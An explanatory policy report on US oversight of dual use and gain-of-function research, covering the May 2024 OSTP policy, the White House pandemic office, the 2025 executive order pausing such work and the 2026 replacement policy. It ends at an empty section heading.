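# The White House pandemic office and the 2024 US policy on dual use research and enhanced pathogens

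## The White House pandemic office and the rules before 2024

The federal government is the largest funder of life sciences research in the United States. Since 2012 it has attached special conditions to the small part of that research that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. On 6 May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, replaced three earlier sets of conditions with one, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) (the "May 2024 policy"). It was due to take effect a year later, but President Trump ordered its revision or replacement the day before. A stricter policy followed in July 2026.

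Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in December 2022 to coordinate the government's preparations for pandemics. The same act called for consistent review of research on enhanced pathogens. OSTP, a separate White House office, wrote the May 2024 policy, though OPPR's name makes it easy to mistake for the author. How much OPPR contributed is uncertain.

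### Dual use and gain of function

Dual use research is legitimate research that someone could also use to cause harm. Much of biology fits that description, so officials use a narrower term, dual use research of concern (DURC), for life sciences work whose knowledge, products or technologies someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to seriously damage public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A well-known example dates from 2005, when American scientists reported that they had reconstructed the extinct influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic to learn why it had killed so many people. That knowledge helps health officials assess new strains of influenza, but it would also interest anyone who wanted to bring back the 1918 virus.

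Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin for diabetics. The dispute is over research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The term became famous in 2011 through the work of two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, that wanted to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Supporters thought the work would show what to watch for in nature, while critics objected that the scientists were creating the threat they feared, which might escape or be copied by others.

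The two ideas overlap, since an experiment that makes a virus more contagious is usually dual use as well. The official terms have changed repeatedly, and the May 2024 policy uses "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPP). A pathogen with pandemic potential is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate to severe disease or death. It is a PEPP if it results from experiments that raise transmissibility or virulence or weaken people's existing immunity.

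### The policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017

In *Statement for the Record*, written for a Senate hearing in July 2024, Gerald Parker traced the American rules to a 2004 National Research Council report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Parker, a veterinarian and former commander of the Army's infectious disease research institute, later joined the Trump White House. The 2004 report, usually called the Fink report, identified seven kinds of experiment that scientists should not perform without a compelling justification and stringent oversight, including experiments that make a pathogen more virulent or help it reach new hosts. Scientists nicknamed the seven the "Seven Deadly Sins". In 2005 the White House set up a panel of outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose 2007 report shaped the first two policies.

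OSTP published those two policies in 2012 and 2014. Both covered a project only if it involved one of fifteen listed agents and toxins and matched one of seven listed kinds of experiment. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for such projects in the research they funded, and the 2014 policy gave corresponding duties to universities and other institutions. When a project met both conditions, the institution and the agency had to be satisfied that its benefits were commensurate with its risks and that the researchers had an adequate plan for reducing those risks. The 2014 policy also covered privately funded projects at any institution that took federal money, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) referred those projects to a suitable agency. Parker noted that the May 2024 policy is weaker in its coverage of privately funded projects.

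The main problem was the list. All fifteen entries were already subject to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess the most dangerous agents and is, by Parker's account, the only part of the American system with the force of law. The DURC policies therefore added a review of the experiment's purpose for agents that the government already controlled, but did not cover any others. No coronavirus was on the list. A laboratory could plan an experiment within the seven categories and need no DURC review if it used an unlisted organism.

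After a series of serious safety breaches at leading American laboratories, the government paused funding for new experiments of this type on avian influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In January 2017 OSTP issued guidance on how departments should review such work in future, titled Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). It covered any project that could reasonably be anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the forerunner of the PEPP, rather than relying on a list of agents as the earlier rules did. The funding agency had to send any such proposal to its parent department for a further review of risks and benefits before funding it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own version that December, which ended the funding pause after about three years.

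No other department followed HHS, whose funding agencies referred only three projects to it between 2017 and 2019. The framework was meant for a small class of work, so three may have been the right number. Outsiders could not tell, because OSTP had published no criteria by which institutions and agencies could reliably recognize projects that needed referral. Parker put part of the blame on the six-page document, which lacked, among other things, an order to implement it, detailed guidance for scientists, review timelines and money.

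The definition was also narrow. It covered only pathogens likely to be highly virulent, so it could exclude one that spread easily but killed a small share of the people it infected. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, showed how much damage such a pathogen can do. The framework also exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance. The pandemic made the long-running debate over such research more politically important because the virus may have come from a laboratory accident, though its origin remains unsettled.

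### The review that began in 2022

In February 2022 federal officials asked the NSABB to examine the DURC policies and the P3CO framework together. That October President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 15, which ordered agencies to carry out a new National Biodefense Strategy. The strategy's implementation plan included an interagency review of how to strengthen the responsible conduct of biological research. In December Congress added a statutory mandate for consistent review across agencies of research proposed for federal funding that could be expected to involve the creation, transfer or use of enhanced pathogens. The mandate is in section 2315 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 (42 U.S.C. 6627).

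In March 2023, the board recommended department-level review for work that could turn any pathogen into a pandemic threat, even one that initially posed no such threat, and said moderate virulence should be enough to qualify. It called for an end to the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also recommended extending DURC review well beyond the fifteen agents and combining the separate strands of oversight into one system. OSTP then invited comments from scientists and biosafety professionals, and the May 2024 policy included much of what the board had proposed.

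### The pandemic office

OPPR's own statute is section 2104 of the same appropriations act. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the underlying bill, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in reaction to the government's poor early response to COVID-19. Under the legal text, as set out in PolicyRisk's *§300hh–3 Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the office's director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness and response and sits on the National Security Council (NSC) and the Domestic Policy Council. The director must coordinate the federal departments before and during an outbreak, oversee the coordination of work on vaccines, drugs and medical supplies, and see that agencies act on the lessons of drills and past responses. The director also chairs a standing working group of departments and reports to Congress every two years.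 The office may employ up to 25 people.

President Biden opened the office in July 2023. It took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, and Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, became its first director on 7 August, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. Nikki Romanik started that month as the first deputy director and chief of staff, according to Romanik's curriculum vitae (2025). In April 2024 Biden abolished the post of COVID-19 response coordinator by executive order and gave its duties to the office's director.

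The office had a wide mandate but no money of its own. Friedrichs told Brenda Goodman, for her 2025 CNN report *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, that doing everything the law required would have cost about $6.8 million a year, which Congress never appropriated. Other agencies lent the office staff and kept paying them. Counts of the staff differ. *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, from the news site NOTUS, put the 2024 peak at 15 employees, while Goodman's figure was about 20. A former leader of the office, writing for Think Global Health, counted more than 20. The total may depend on who counted as staff, since nearly everyone was on loan.

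They spent much of their time on outbreaks. When bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held daily calls among the health and agriculture agencies, and he was still holding them weekly when the administration ended. His staff also wrote a Playbook for Biological Incident Response, a plan for how agencies should work together when an outbreak begins.

Trump had said during the 2024 campaign that he would probably disband the office, which he considered a waste of money. He could not abolish it alone, because it exists by statute, but he could leave it empty. His administration inherited six OPPR staff members in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. In February several news outlets reported that Parker would be the new director. According to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say*, infectious disease experts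 greeted the reports with "palpable relief". The former OPPR leader in Think Global Health wrote that this appointment never came about and that Parker worked at the NSC as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Goodman gave him the same title. This account is more credible than that of NOTUS, which was still describing Parker in 2026 as the official appointed to lead OPPR. Parker resigned in July 2025, leaving the White House with no senior official in charge of pandemic preparedness or biosecurity.

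Moving the work to the NSC also made it less transparent. Goodman reported that members of the public could request OPPR's records, but that the law shields the NSC's from disclosure. Murray objected that Congress had made OPPR a separate office for a reason.

The post stayed vacant until early July 2026, when the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR. Brenner, a physician, had been the second-ranking official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and was then a senior counselor to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. She came on loan from HHS to help with several simultaneous outbreaks, including a large Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. She was the office's only official, and a former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run it as "an army of one". The White House responded that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy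 Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. On 16 July the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed records requests with OPPR and HHS to find out which response plans were in force, since the administration had reportedly abandoned earlier playbooks and published little about what replaced them.

Brenner may have already left OPPR. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reported that the administration made her acting FDA commissioner on 30 November 2026. The report did not mention OPPR, so it is unclear whether she also keeps that post. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as OPPR's director, but KFF updates the list only occasionally.

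### Who wrote the May 2024 policy

OSTP formally issued the policy, on the authority of National Security Memorandum 15 and 42 U.S.C. 6627. The policy mentions OPPR's director only as a recipient of the agencies' annual reports, along with the president's national security adviser and the director of OSTP.

OPPR could still have helped with the May 2024 policy behind the scenes. Its statute gives the director a leading role in the National Biodefense Strategy, from which the policy came, and requires the director to consult OSTP's director on relevant research, though it does not require the office to write rules for laboratories. NOTUS paraphrased several former officials as crediting the office with an important role in "getting biothreat policy out the door". The remark comes just before a passage on gain-of-function rules, so the officials may well have had the May 2024 policy in mind,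 but they did not name it or describe anything OPPR did for it.

The other evidence suggests that OPPR played a modest part in the policy at most. The NSABB had already reported when Friedrichs took office, and OSTP published the finished policy nine months later. The Think Global Health essay lists many of the office's achievements, from the mpox response to the supply of critical drugs, but not the policy. The omission is weak evidence, since the essay is mainly about outbreaks. Two months after the policy came out, Parker thanked career professionals across the government for writing it and did not single out any office. OPPR may have taken a draft that others had begun and helped move it through the agencies. This is a guess based on OPPR's job as a coordinating office, and nobody involved has publicly described its part in any detail.

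## What the May 2024 policy covered and how review worked

The May 2024 policy covered two categories of research. Category 1 was DURC with listed agents, where the main concern was that someone might misuse the results. Category 2 was work that would create or use a PEPP or an extinct pandemic pathogen, where the danger was that the pathogen might escape or someone might release it. Work that met both definitions went into Category 2, which had the stricter review.

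The policy set a three-part test for each category. OSTP published a much longer companion for scientists and administrators on the same day, *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), which has hypothetical cases and a checklist of agents.

### The test for Category 1

A project belonged in Category 1 if it involved a listed agent, scientists could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, and the institution or funding agency judged the work to be dual use research of concern (DURC).

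The list relied on classifications that laboratories already used. It included every select agent, which is any pathogen or toxin regulated under the Federal Select Agent Program. Todd Kuiken's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) counts 68 of them, compared with the 15 agents and toxins covered by the 2014 policy.

The list also used NIH's Risk Groups, which rank microbes from 1 to 4 by their effect on a healthy adult. Risk Group 4 pathogens are likely to cause serious or fatal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment available. Risk Group 3 pathogens can also kill, but a vaccine or treatment may exist. The policy covered all of Risk Group 4 and most of Risk Group 3. It left out HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium, the milder clade of mpox virus and a few others. Officials reasoned that these were unlikely to pose a major threat because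 of factors such as low transmissibility or the availability of several classes of effective drugs. A human pathogen with no Risk Group was on the list if federal guidance recommended handling it at Biosafety Level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of laboratory containment.

The new list closed some of the gaps in the older rules. It included the viruses that cause SARS, MERS and COVID-19, as well as several plant pathogens.

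The nine outcomes were broad. An experiment qualified if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would:

- make a pathogen spread more easily within or between host species;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
- make a toxin more poisonous, or produce a new one;
- make a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to disseminate;
- change the hosts or tissues that it affects;
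- make it harder to detect with standard tests;
- make it resistant to drugs, vaccines or other treatments;
- help it overcome immunity from vaccination or earlier infection; or
- make a host population more susceptible to it.

A project with a listed agent and a listed outcome fell into Category 1 only if it was also judged to be DURC. The guidance describes a hypothetical yellow fever project in which one part looks for variants that escape the vaccine and the other looks for variants that resist experimental drugs. Reviewers might place only the vaccine work in Category 1, because there is no approved yellow fever drug that a resistant virus could make less effective.

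### The test for Category 2

Category 2 had no list of agents. To fall into it, a project had to involve a pathogen with pandemic potential or be reasonably likely to produce one. The project also had to be expected to lead to one of four outcomes or actions. Finally, reviewers had to find that the work would develop, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), or an extinct pandemic pathogen, that might significantly threaten public health, the capacity of health systems or national security.

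The guidance's benchmark for pandemic potential was sustained spread between people, with each case causing more than one other on average. Reviewers could judge severity from hospitalization and death rates, but there were no fixed cutoffs. The guidance did not count natural Ebola virus as a pathogen with pandemic potential because none of its outbreaks since 1976 had become a pandemic, although one review of published estimates put it above the benchmark, at about two new infections per case. A pathogen's status could also change. SARS-CoV-2 qualified in early 2020 but no longer did by May 2024, when vaccines, treatments and widespread immunity had reduced the threat.

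Three of the four outcomes were the changes that define a PEPP: greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans. A natural pathogen was never a PEPP, however dangerous it was. But an experiment could qualify even if the starting pathogen lacked pandemic potential. For example, an experiment on Ebola virus could qualify if it might make the virus spread far more easily.

The remaining item on the list was making, using or transferring an extinct or eradicated pandemic pathogen or a previously identified PEPP. The policy named the smallpox viruses and the 1918 influenza virus as extinct or eradicated, and the guidance added the H2N2 influenza that circulated from 1957 to 1968. Any research with one of these viruses belonged in Category 2, even if the researchers did not plan to modify the virus.

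### "Reasonably anticipated" and the usual exclusions

Both tests depended on what scientists could reasonably anticipate. An outcome met that standard if people with relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". It did not have to be the most likely result or have a 50% chance. The guidance gives the example of a pandemic influenza study in which experts expect the virus to become weaker but think it might become more transmissible. That study would need Category 2 review because an accidental release would have serious consequences. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. If one occurred anyway, the researchers had to stop and report it.

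Category 2 normally excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, as long as nobody altered the pathogen to make it more transmissible or virulent in humans. It also normally excluded research on vaccines and the development of antivirals against circulating human viruses. The 2017 framework had exempted surveillance and vaccine development outright, while the May 2024 policy only presumed that they were safe enough. In one hypothetical case in the guidance, a researcher plans to weaken seasonal influenza for a vaccine but refers the project for Category 2 assessment because the changes might instead help the virus evade immunity. Work outside Category 2 could still fall into Category 1.

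Neither category included research done only on computers, for which the policy merely encouraged voluntary review.

### An avian influenza proposal

Suppose a university researcher asks NIH to fund a study of whether a highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between people. The disputed experiments of 2011 addressed a similar question.

The proposal meets the Category 1 criteria. Highly pathogenic avian influenza virus is a select agent because it threatens poultry. The study could increase the virus's transmissibility and change its host range, both listed outcomes. Reviewers would very probably call it DURC, since someone could misuse knowledge of how a bird virus becomes contagious among people.

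Showing that the study falls under Category 2 takes one more step, because the guidance does not treat natural H5N1 as a pathogen with pandemic potential. The virus has killed perhaps 40 to 50% of people with detected infections, though mild cases may have gone uncounted, but it rarely passes from one person to another. The study tests whether it could acquire the ability to spread efficiently. A virus that did so and still caused severe disease would have pandemic potential, and it would be a PEPP because an experiment had produced it. Greater transmissibility in humans is one of the four listed outcomes, and such a virus would plainly threaten public health.

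Arguing that the virus will most likely fail to adapt would not take the study out of Category 2 unless experts thought success highly unlikely, since the result that a study sets out to test usually counts as one that scientists can reasonably anticipate. The guidance also assigns Category 2 to work that helps H5 or H7 bird flu viruses spread between people. Because the proposal meets both tests, it goes into Category 2, and the plan for managing its risks must also deal with possible misuse of the results. If reviewers decided that spread between people was too unlikely, the study could still be in Category 1 because of the danger to animals.

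### From proposal to decision

The researcher, whom the policy calls the principal investigator, would first flag the proposal to NIH. Investigators had to judge only whether the agent and the possible outcomes were within the policy's scope, and others assessed the risk.

NIH would then review the proposal's scientific merit in the usual way and notify the university only if it was considering funding the work. This spared universities from assessing projects that had no chance of a grant.

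An institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with expertise in biosafety and containment, then decided whether the work was in Category 1, Category 2 or neither. A university could set up a new committee, use its existing biosafety committee or rely on an outside one, including a commercial service. Members with a role or a direct financial interest in a project could not review it. The university had 30 days after the review to report the result to the funding agency, which checked the decision and could overrule it. Investigators who disagreed with their IRE could appeal within the university.

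For work in either category, the IRE and the investigator then weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a risk mitigation plan. The plan might change the experiment, add safety measures or require extra training. It also covered publication, with options ranging from full release to withholding certain details or not publishing at all. The university had 90 days from the IRE's determination to submit the plan.

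A Category 1 project went to a review group within the funding agency, with expertise in science, biosafety, national security and ethics. The bird flu study would go to a review group at HHS, NIH's parent department. Its members had to come from offices that did not report directly to the head of the agency component that might fund the work. In both categories, law enforcement and intelligence officials had a chance to share relevant information.

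The department's reviewers judged each proposal on seven criteria. The science had to be sound, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer method that was feasible and equally effective. The investigator and the university had to be able to do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents. The researchers had to plan to communicate the results responsibly, the funding had to allow continuing oversight, and the work had to be ethically justifiable. If a proposal failed any of these criteria, the reviewers had to recommend against funding it. Otherwise they could approve it as it stood or ask for changes. The Congressional Research Service found that the criteria had changed little from the 2017 framework.

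The reviewers' recommendation did not bind the funding agency, which made the final decision. The agency had to give the reviewers 72 hours' notice before starting to fund a project, and the department had to record any substantive departure from their advice. The policy also set a minimum rank for the person who decided. For Category 2, this was an assistant secretary or an official with statutory responsibility for awards, either of whom could delegate the decision to someone ranked no lower than a deputy assistant secretary. For Category 1, it was a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top management tier of the civil service, or an official with the same statutory responsibility.

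Agencies were to finish their review within 90 days of receiving the plan, "to the extent practicable". If the university and the agency both used their full 90 days, about six months would pass between the IRE's determination and the end of federal review. The policy set no limit on how long the IRE could take to make it.

After the award, investigators had to report progress once a year for Category 1 research and twice a year for Category 2, and the IRE had to review the plan at least annually. Agencies were also to phase in inspections if they had the money and authority.

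### Waivers, penalties and public reports

In an emergency, the head of a department that funded covered research could suspend the review process for all proposals on a particular agent. The department head had to find that the research was urgent, that the emergency response required the suspension, and that the benefits exceeded the risks. A suspension lasted 180 days, and the policy set no limit on renewals. Other legal requirements, such as those for select agents, still applied.

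The penalties were financial. If an investigator or institution broke the rules, an agency could suspend, limit or end funding for the project. It could also deny future funding to that project and to other life sciences research at the same institution. The policy was not a law, and agencies enforced it through the terms of each grant. Institutions had to report their own violations within 30 days of learning of them.

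The policy would have given the public limited information. Universities had to publish their review procedures but not the details of individual cases. Agencies were to publish a joint annual report describing the types of Category 2 experiments they had funded, along with the expected benefits, risks and safeguards. Their separate reports to White House officials would have covered both categories.

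The policy also barred federal funding for research in either category in certain countries, unless circumstances were exceptional. The initial list was China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

### Research without federal money

Much less of the policy applied to research that the government did not pay for. If a university or company took federal money but paid for a risky project from another source, an agency with the legal authority was supposed to require the institution to attest that it oversaw such projects under the same framework. The institution's own IRE would manage the process, and the institution would report the number of such studies each year.

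Even this requirement depended on the agency. NIH (2025) "strongly encouraged" its grantees to oversee such work but did not require them to attest that they did. NIH funded most of the research in question, so its decision removed most of the requirement. The policy only encouraged institutions with no federal money for life sciences research to follow it, although any that held select agents still had to follow the select agent regulations.

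This left out an uncertain amount of research. A 2023 study by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector, but nobody knew how much of that research would have met either test.

### The year of preparation

Agencies and institutions had a year to prepare. OSTP set up an email address for questions and comments when it released the policy, but universities mainly wanted to hear from NIH, their largest funder.

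In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met in Reno, Nevada, to discuss how they would apply the policy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reported that participants supported the policy's goals but found key terms ambiguous. They did not know what agencies would expect of a mitigation plan or an inspection, and feared that two universities could interpret the same rule differently. The organizers invited participants through professional networks, so their views may not represent the whole profession.

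NIH published its implementation notice on 10 January 2025, less than four months before the deadline. New applicants would submit their documents at the "Just-in-Time" stage, when NIH asks for final paperwork from applicants it may fund. NIH also extended the rules to existing grants, whose holders would send an assessment with their next progress report. This extension added considerably to the work, since the policy mentioned only awards issued on or after 6 May 2025. NIH left the format and content of the documents to later notices.

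Universities had to find out which of their laboratories the policy affected, appoint an IRE and an official contact for dual use research, train staff, create an appeals process and certify their compliance each year. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, warned that IREs would have many more projects to screen, including some with toxin amounts small enough to be exempt under the earlier rules. West worked for COGR, an association of research universities, and Bohn was president of ABSA International, the main biosafety association.

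Some institutions adapted their existing committees, staff roles and forms. The University of Maryland (UMD) used its biosafety committee as the IRE and its biosafety officer as the official contact, and asked every biological laboratory to complete a survey when submitting a project to the committee. The nonprofit Health Research, Inc. revised an existing item on its proposal approval form to ask about both categories on 29 April 2025, a week before the deadline (HRI, 2025).

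There seems to be no published estimate of what these preparations cost or how many staff they required. West and Bohn suggested that each institution survey its researchers and work out its own figures. Participants at the Reno workshop complained that the policy created administrative work without funding it.

By late March, NIH had not supplied the promised details. Schultz-Cherry, Bohn and Owens (2025) wrote to NIH's acting director on behalf of the American Society for Microbiology, ABSA and COGR to ask for a meeting. They said their members were increasingly worried about being able to comply, and that it was unclear whom to ask after the change of president and the turnover at NIH.

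Trump signed the 2025 order on 5 May. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's January notice and called the May 2024 policy "proposed", although OSTP had issued the final version a year earlier.

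## The 2025 order and the 2026 replacement

Executive Order 14292 (the "2025 order") set in motion a pause in federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the May 2024 policy. In the order, titled *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing such research with too little oversight and of approving federal money for life sciences research in China.

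### What the order required

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that would make it more pathogenic or more transmissible. The work had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences", a term the order did not define. It also had to seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes. Six largely matched the nine outcomes in Category 1 of the May 2024 policy: making an agent or toxin more harmful, disrupting immunity, conferring resistance to treatment or detection, increasing stability or spread, changing the host range, and making a human population more susceptible. The seventh was creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent or toxin.

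Category 1 of the 2024 policy applied only to listed agents and let an agency fund the work after review, while the 2025 order had no list of agents and stopped the work.

In the 2025 order, Trump told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write guidance for agencies on suspending dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the replacement policy was complete. Agency heads could make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP.

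The guidance had to end all funding for DGOF research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" and in any other country whose oversight fell short of American standards. Agencies also had to stop funding other life sciences research in those countries if it could reasonably pose a threat to health, safety, and economic or national security. The order gave China as its only example of a country of concern, and the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), added Iran.

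The penalties were to become part of every federal life sciences grant and contract. An institution that broke the rules could lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years. A violation by one researcher could count as a violation by the employer. Recipients also had to agree that compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money.

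Trump gave OSTP three deadlines. By 3 August 2025 (90 days), it had to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which is meant to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them. By 2 September (120 days), it had to replace the May 2024 policy with one that had stronger independent oversight, audits, a clearer scope and a public source of information about the research it covered. By 1 November (180 days), it had to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal money and propose any legislation needed to carry it out.

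### Whether the May 2024 policy ever took effect

The order did not repeal or postpone the May 2024 policy, which was due to take effect the next day, so the order could be interpreted in different ways.

NIH held that the order superseded its implementation of the policy. It did not formally rescind its January notice until 7 May, a day after the start date, but there is no sign that it applied the notice. In a notice to its grantees, the Department of Agriculture took the same position and set reporting deadlines for late June.

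As of 9 May, only NIH had told its grantees how it would carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had to decide for themselves what to do about the other agencies. The University of California advised its campuses to keep following its own version of the policy for any agency that had not withdrawn, according to the UC Santa Barbara newsletter *Impact of EO on DURC-PEPP Policy Implementation*. The University of Georgia's information sheet for researchers, *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, lists the policy as having "entered effect" on 6 May 2025, alongside the order.

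Neither university named an agency that was enforcing the policy, so their statements are better evidence that the universities were cautious than that agencies were applying it. The May 2024 policy did not operate at NIH or USDA. Other funders, such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, seem to have issued no public notice applying or dropping the policy. It may have been nominally in force there, but there is no evidence that any agency reviewed a project under it. *Research Reviews*, a public list kept by ASPR, the preparedness agency within HHS, has one heading for 2013 to 2024 and another for 2026, but none for 2025.

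### The pause at NIH

On 7 May 2025, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and told grantees to look for such work in their current projects. It could not start suspending grants until OSTP supplied guidance.

On 18 June, after receiving that guidance, NIH announced that it would terminate support for the foreign projects covered by the order and suspend all other DGOF research. The suspension also applied to NIH's own laboratories and to unfunded collaborations. Grantees had until 30 June to finish reviewing their work and report anything that NIH had missed. NIH refused to consider requests for exceptions, although the order allowed for them.

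USDA asked its grantees to list every project that met or might meet the definition, and to explain the research's value to American agriculture. Its version of the definition omitted the condition about significant societal consequences. A grantee who relied on that version could have reported work on a minor plant disease that posed no danger to society.

NIH suspended more than 40 awards that summer, according to reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* cited by Treatment Action Group, a nonprofit that campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis. The group itself counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, more than the press had reported. The estimate that about half the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis therefore combines the press total with the group's count. *Science* also obtained a letter to the White House in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director,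 identified another 172 awards for possible suspension. It is unclear how many of those NIH suspended.

NIH officials disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on pathogens, had identified projects that might fall under the definition. Its staff then assessed them and removed some that they judged not to be DGOF research. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that assessment inappropriate and said Memoli had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

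The tuberculosis grants show how much the scope had changed. Category 1 had left out the tuberculosis bacterium, but the order could cover a project regardless of the agent it used. Tuberculosis researchers often grow drug-resistant strains to learn how resistance arises, which closely resembles one of the seven outcomes. The order gave no guidance on how to judge whether such an experiment could have significant societal consequences.

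In a letter to NIH's director on 29 July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology objected on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics and making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

### A replacement almost 11 months late

The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. In an account dated 20 January 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, still described the NIH suspension as lasting until OSTP's new policy took effect. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

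The White House does not seem to have explained the delay, and neither the policy nor the NIH notice issued with it gives a reason. Parker's resignation in July 2025, weeks before the policy was due, may have contributed, and so may OSTP's need to settle the text with the national security adviser and many agencies, but these are guesses.

OSTP also appears to have missed the 180-day deadline for a strategy on research done without federal money. According to a footnote in the new policy, an interagency working group "will" explore regulatory and legislative options, which suggests that the strategy was still unfinished almost nine months after it was due. The policy does not mention synthetic DNA screening, so it does not show whether OSTP completed that task.

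### What the 2026 policy bars

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the May 2024 policy and the three older frameworks. The select agent regulations still apply.

| | May 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | A list for Category 1, no list for Category 2 | Any harmful biological agent or biologically derived toxin |
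| Highest-risk research | Eligible for funding after departmental review | Not eligible for federal funding |
| Federal reviewer | The funding agency or its department | One government-wide board |
| Institution's assessment | After the agency showed interest in funding the work | Before every application |
| Work abroad | No funding for Category 1 or 2 research in listed countries, except in rare cases | No funding for any life sciences research involving "entities of concern" |
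| Longest ban on future funding | Not specified | Five years |

The policy keeps the order's seven outcomes but extends them. The outcome concerning susceptibility now covers animals and plants as well as people. Making an agent more harmful includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. A project can also qualify if it has "a substantial risk" of producing an outcome, even if nobody intends it.

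Like the order, the policy requires that the research, in addition to having an outcome, be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". It defines these as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses affecting an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several areas can add up to a significant one, and the harm can come from dangerous information. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to vaccines, drugs or other medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

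The policy describes this as a shift from lists of agents to an assessment of risk, and Cobb describes it similarly. That is accurate for Category 1 and the older DURC policies, but Category 2 and the 2017 framework already had no list.

### The line between DGOF and potential DGOF research

Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research. "Potential DGOF research" is work that could result in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an outside board has reviewed it and confirmed that it is not DGOF research.

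The proposed H5N1 bird flu study would almost certainly be ineligible. Its goal is to change the virus's host range and make it spread more easily between people, and the resulting virus could cause a pandemic. Under the May 2024 policy, HHS reviewers could have approved the study with safeguards.

A project that weakens seasonal influenza for a vaccine, but might accidentally help the virus evade immunity, is harder to classify. If the risk is substantial and reviewers do not think the vaccine's benefits outweigh the possible harm, the project is DGOF research and cannot receive federal money. If the risk is smaller but still real, the project may be potential DGOF research. The policy keeps the May 2024 definition of "the potential" for an outcome as a non-trivial likelihood. It does not define "substantial risk", so reviewers have no fixed point at which a project becomes ineligible.

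The purpose of a risk mitigation plan has also changed. Under the May 2024 policy, the plan described how researchers would do risky work safely. The new policy requires the plan to change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. One passage goes further and rules out using the plan to allow even potential DGOF research, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's provision for funding such research after review.

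### Attestations, review and audits

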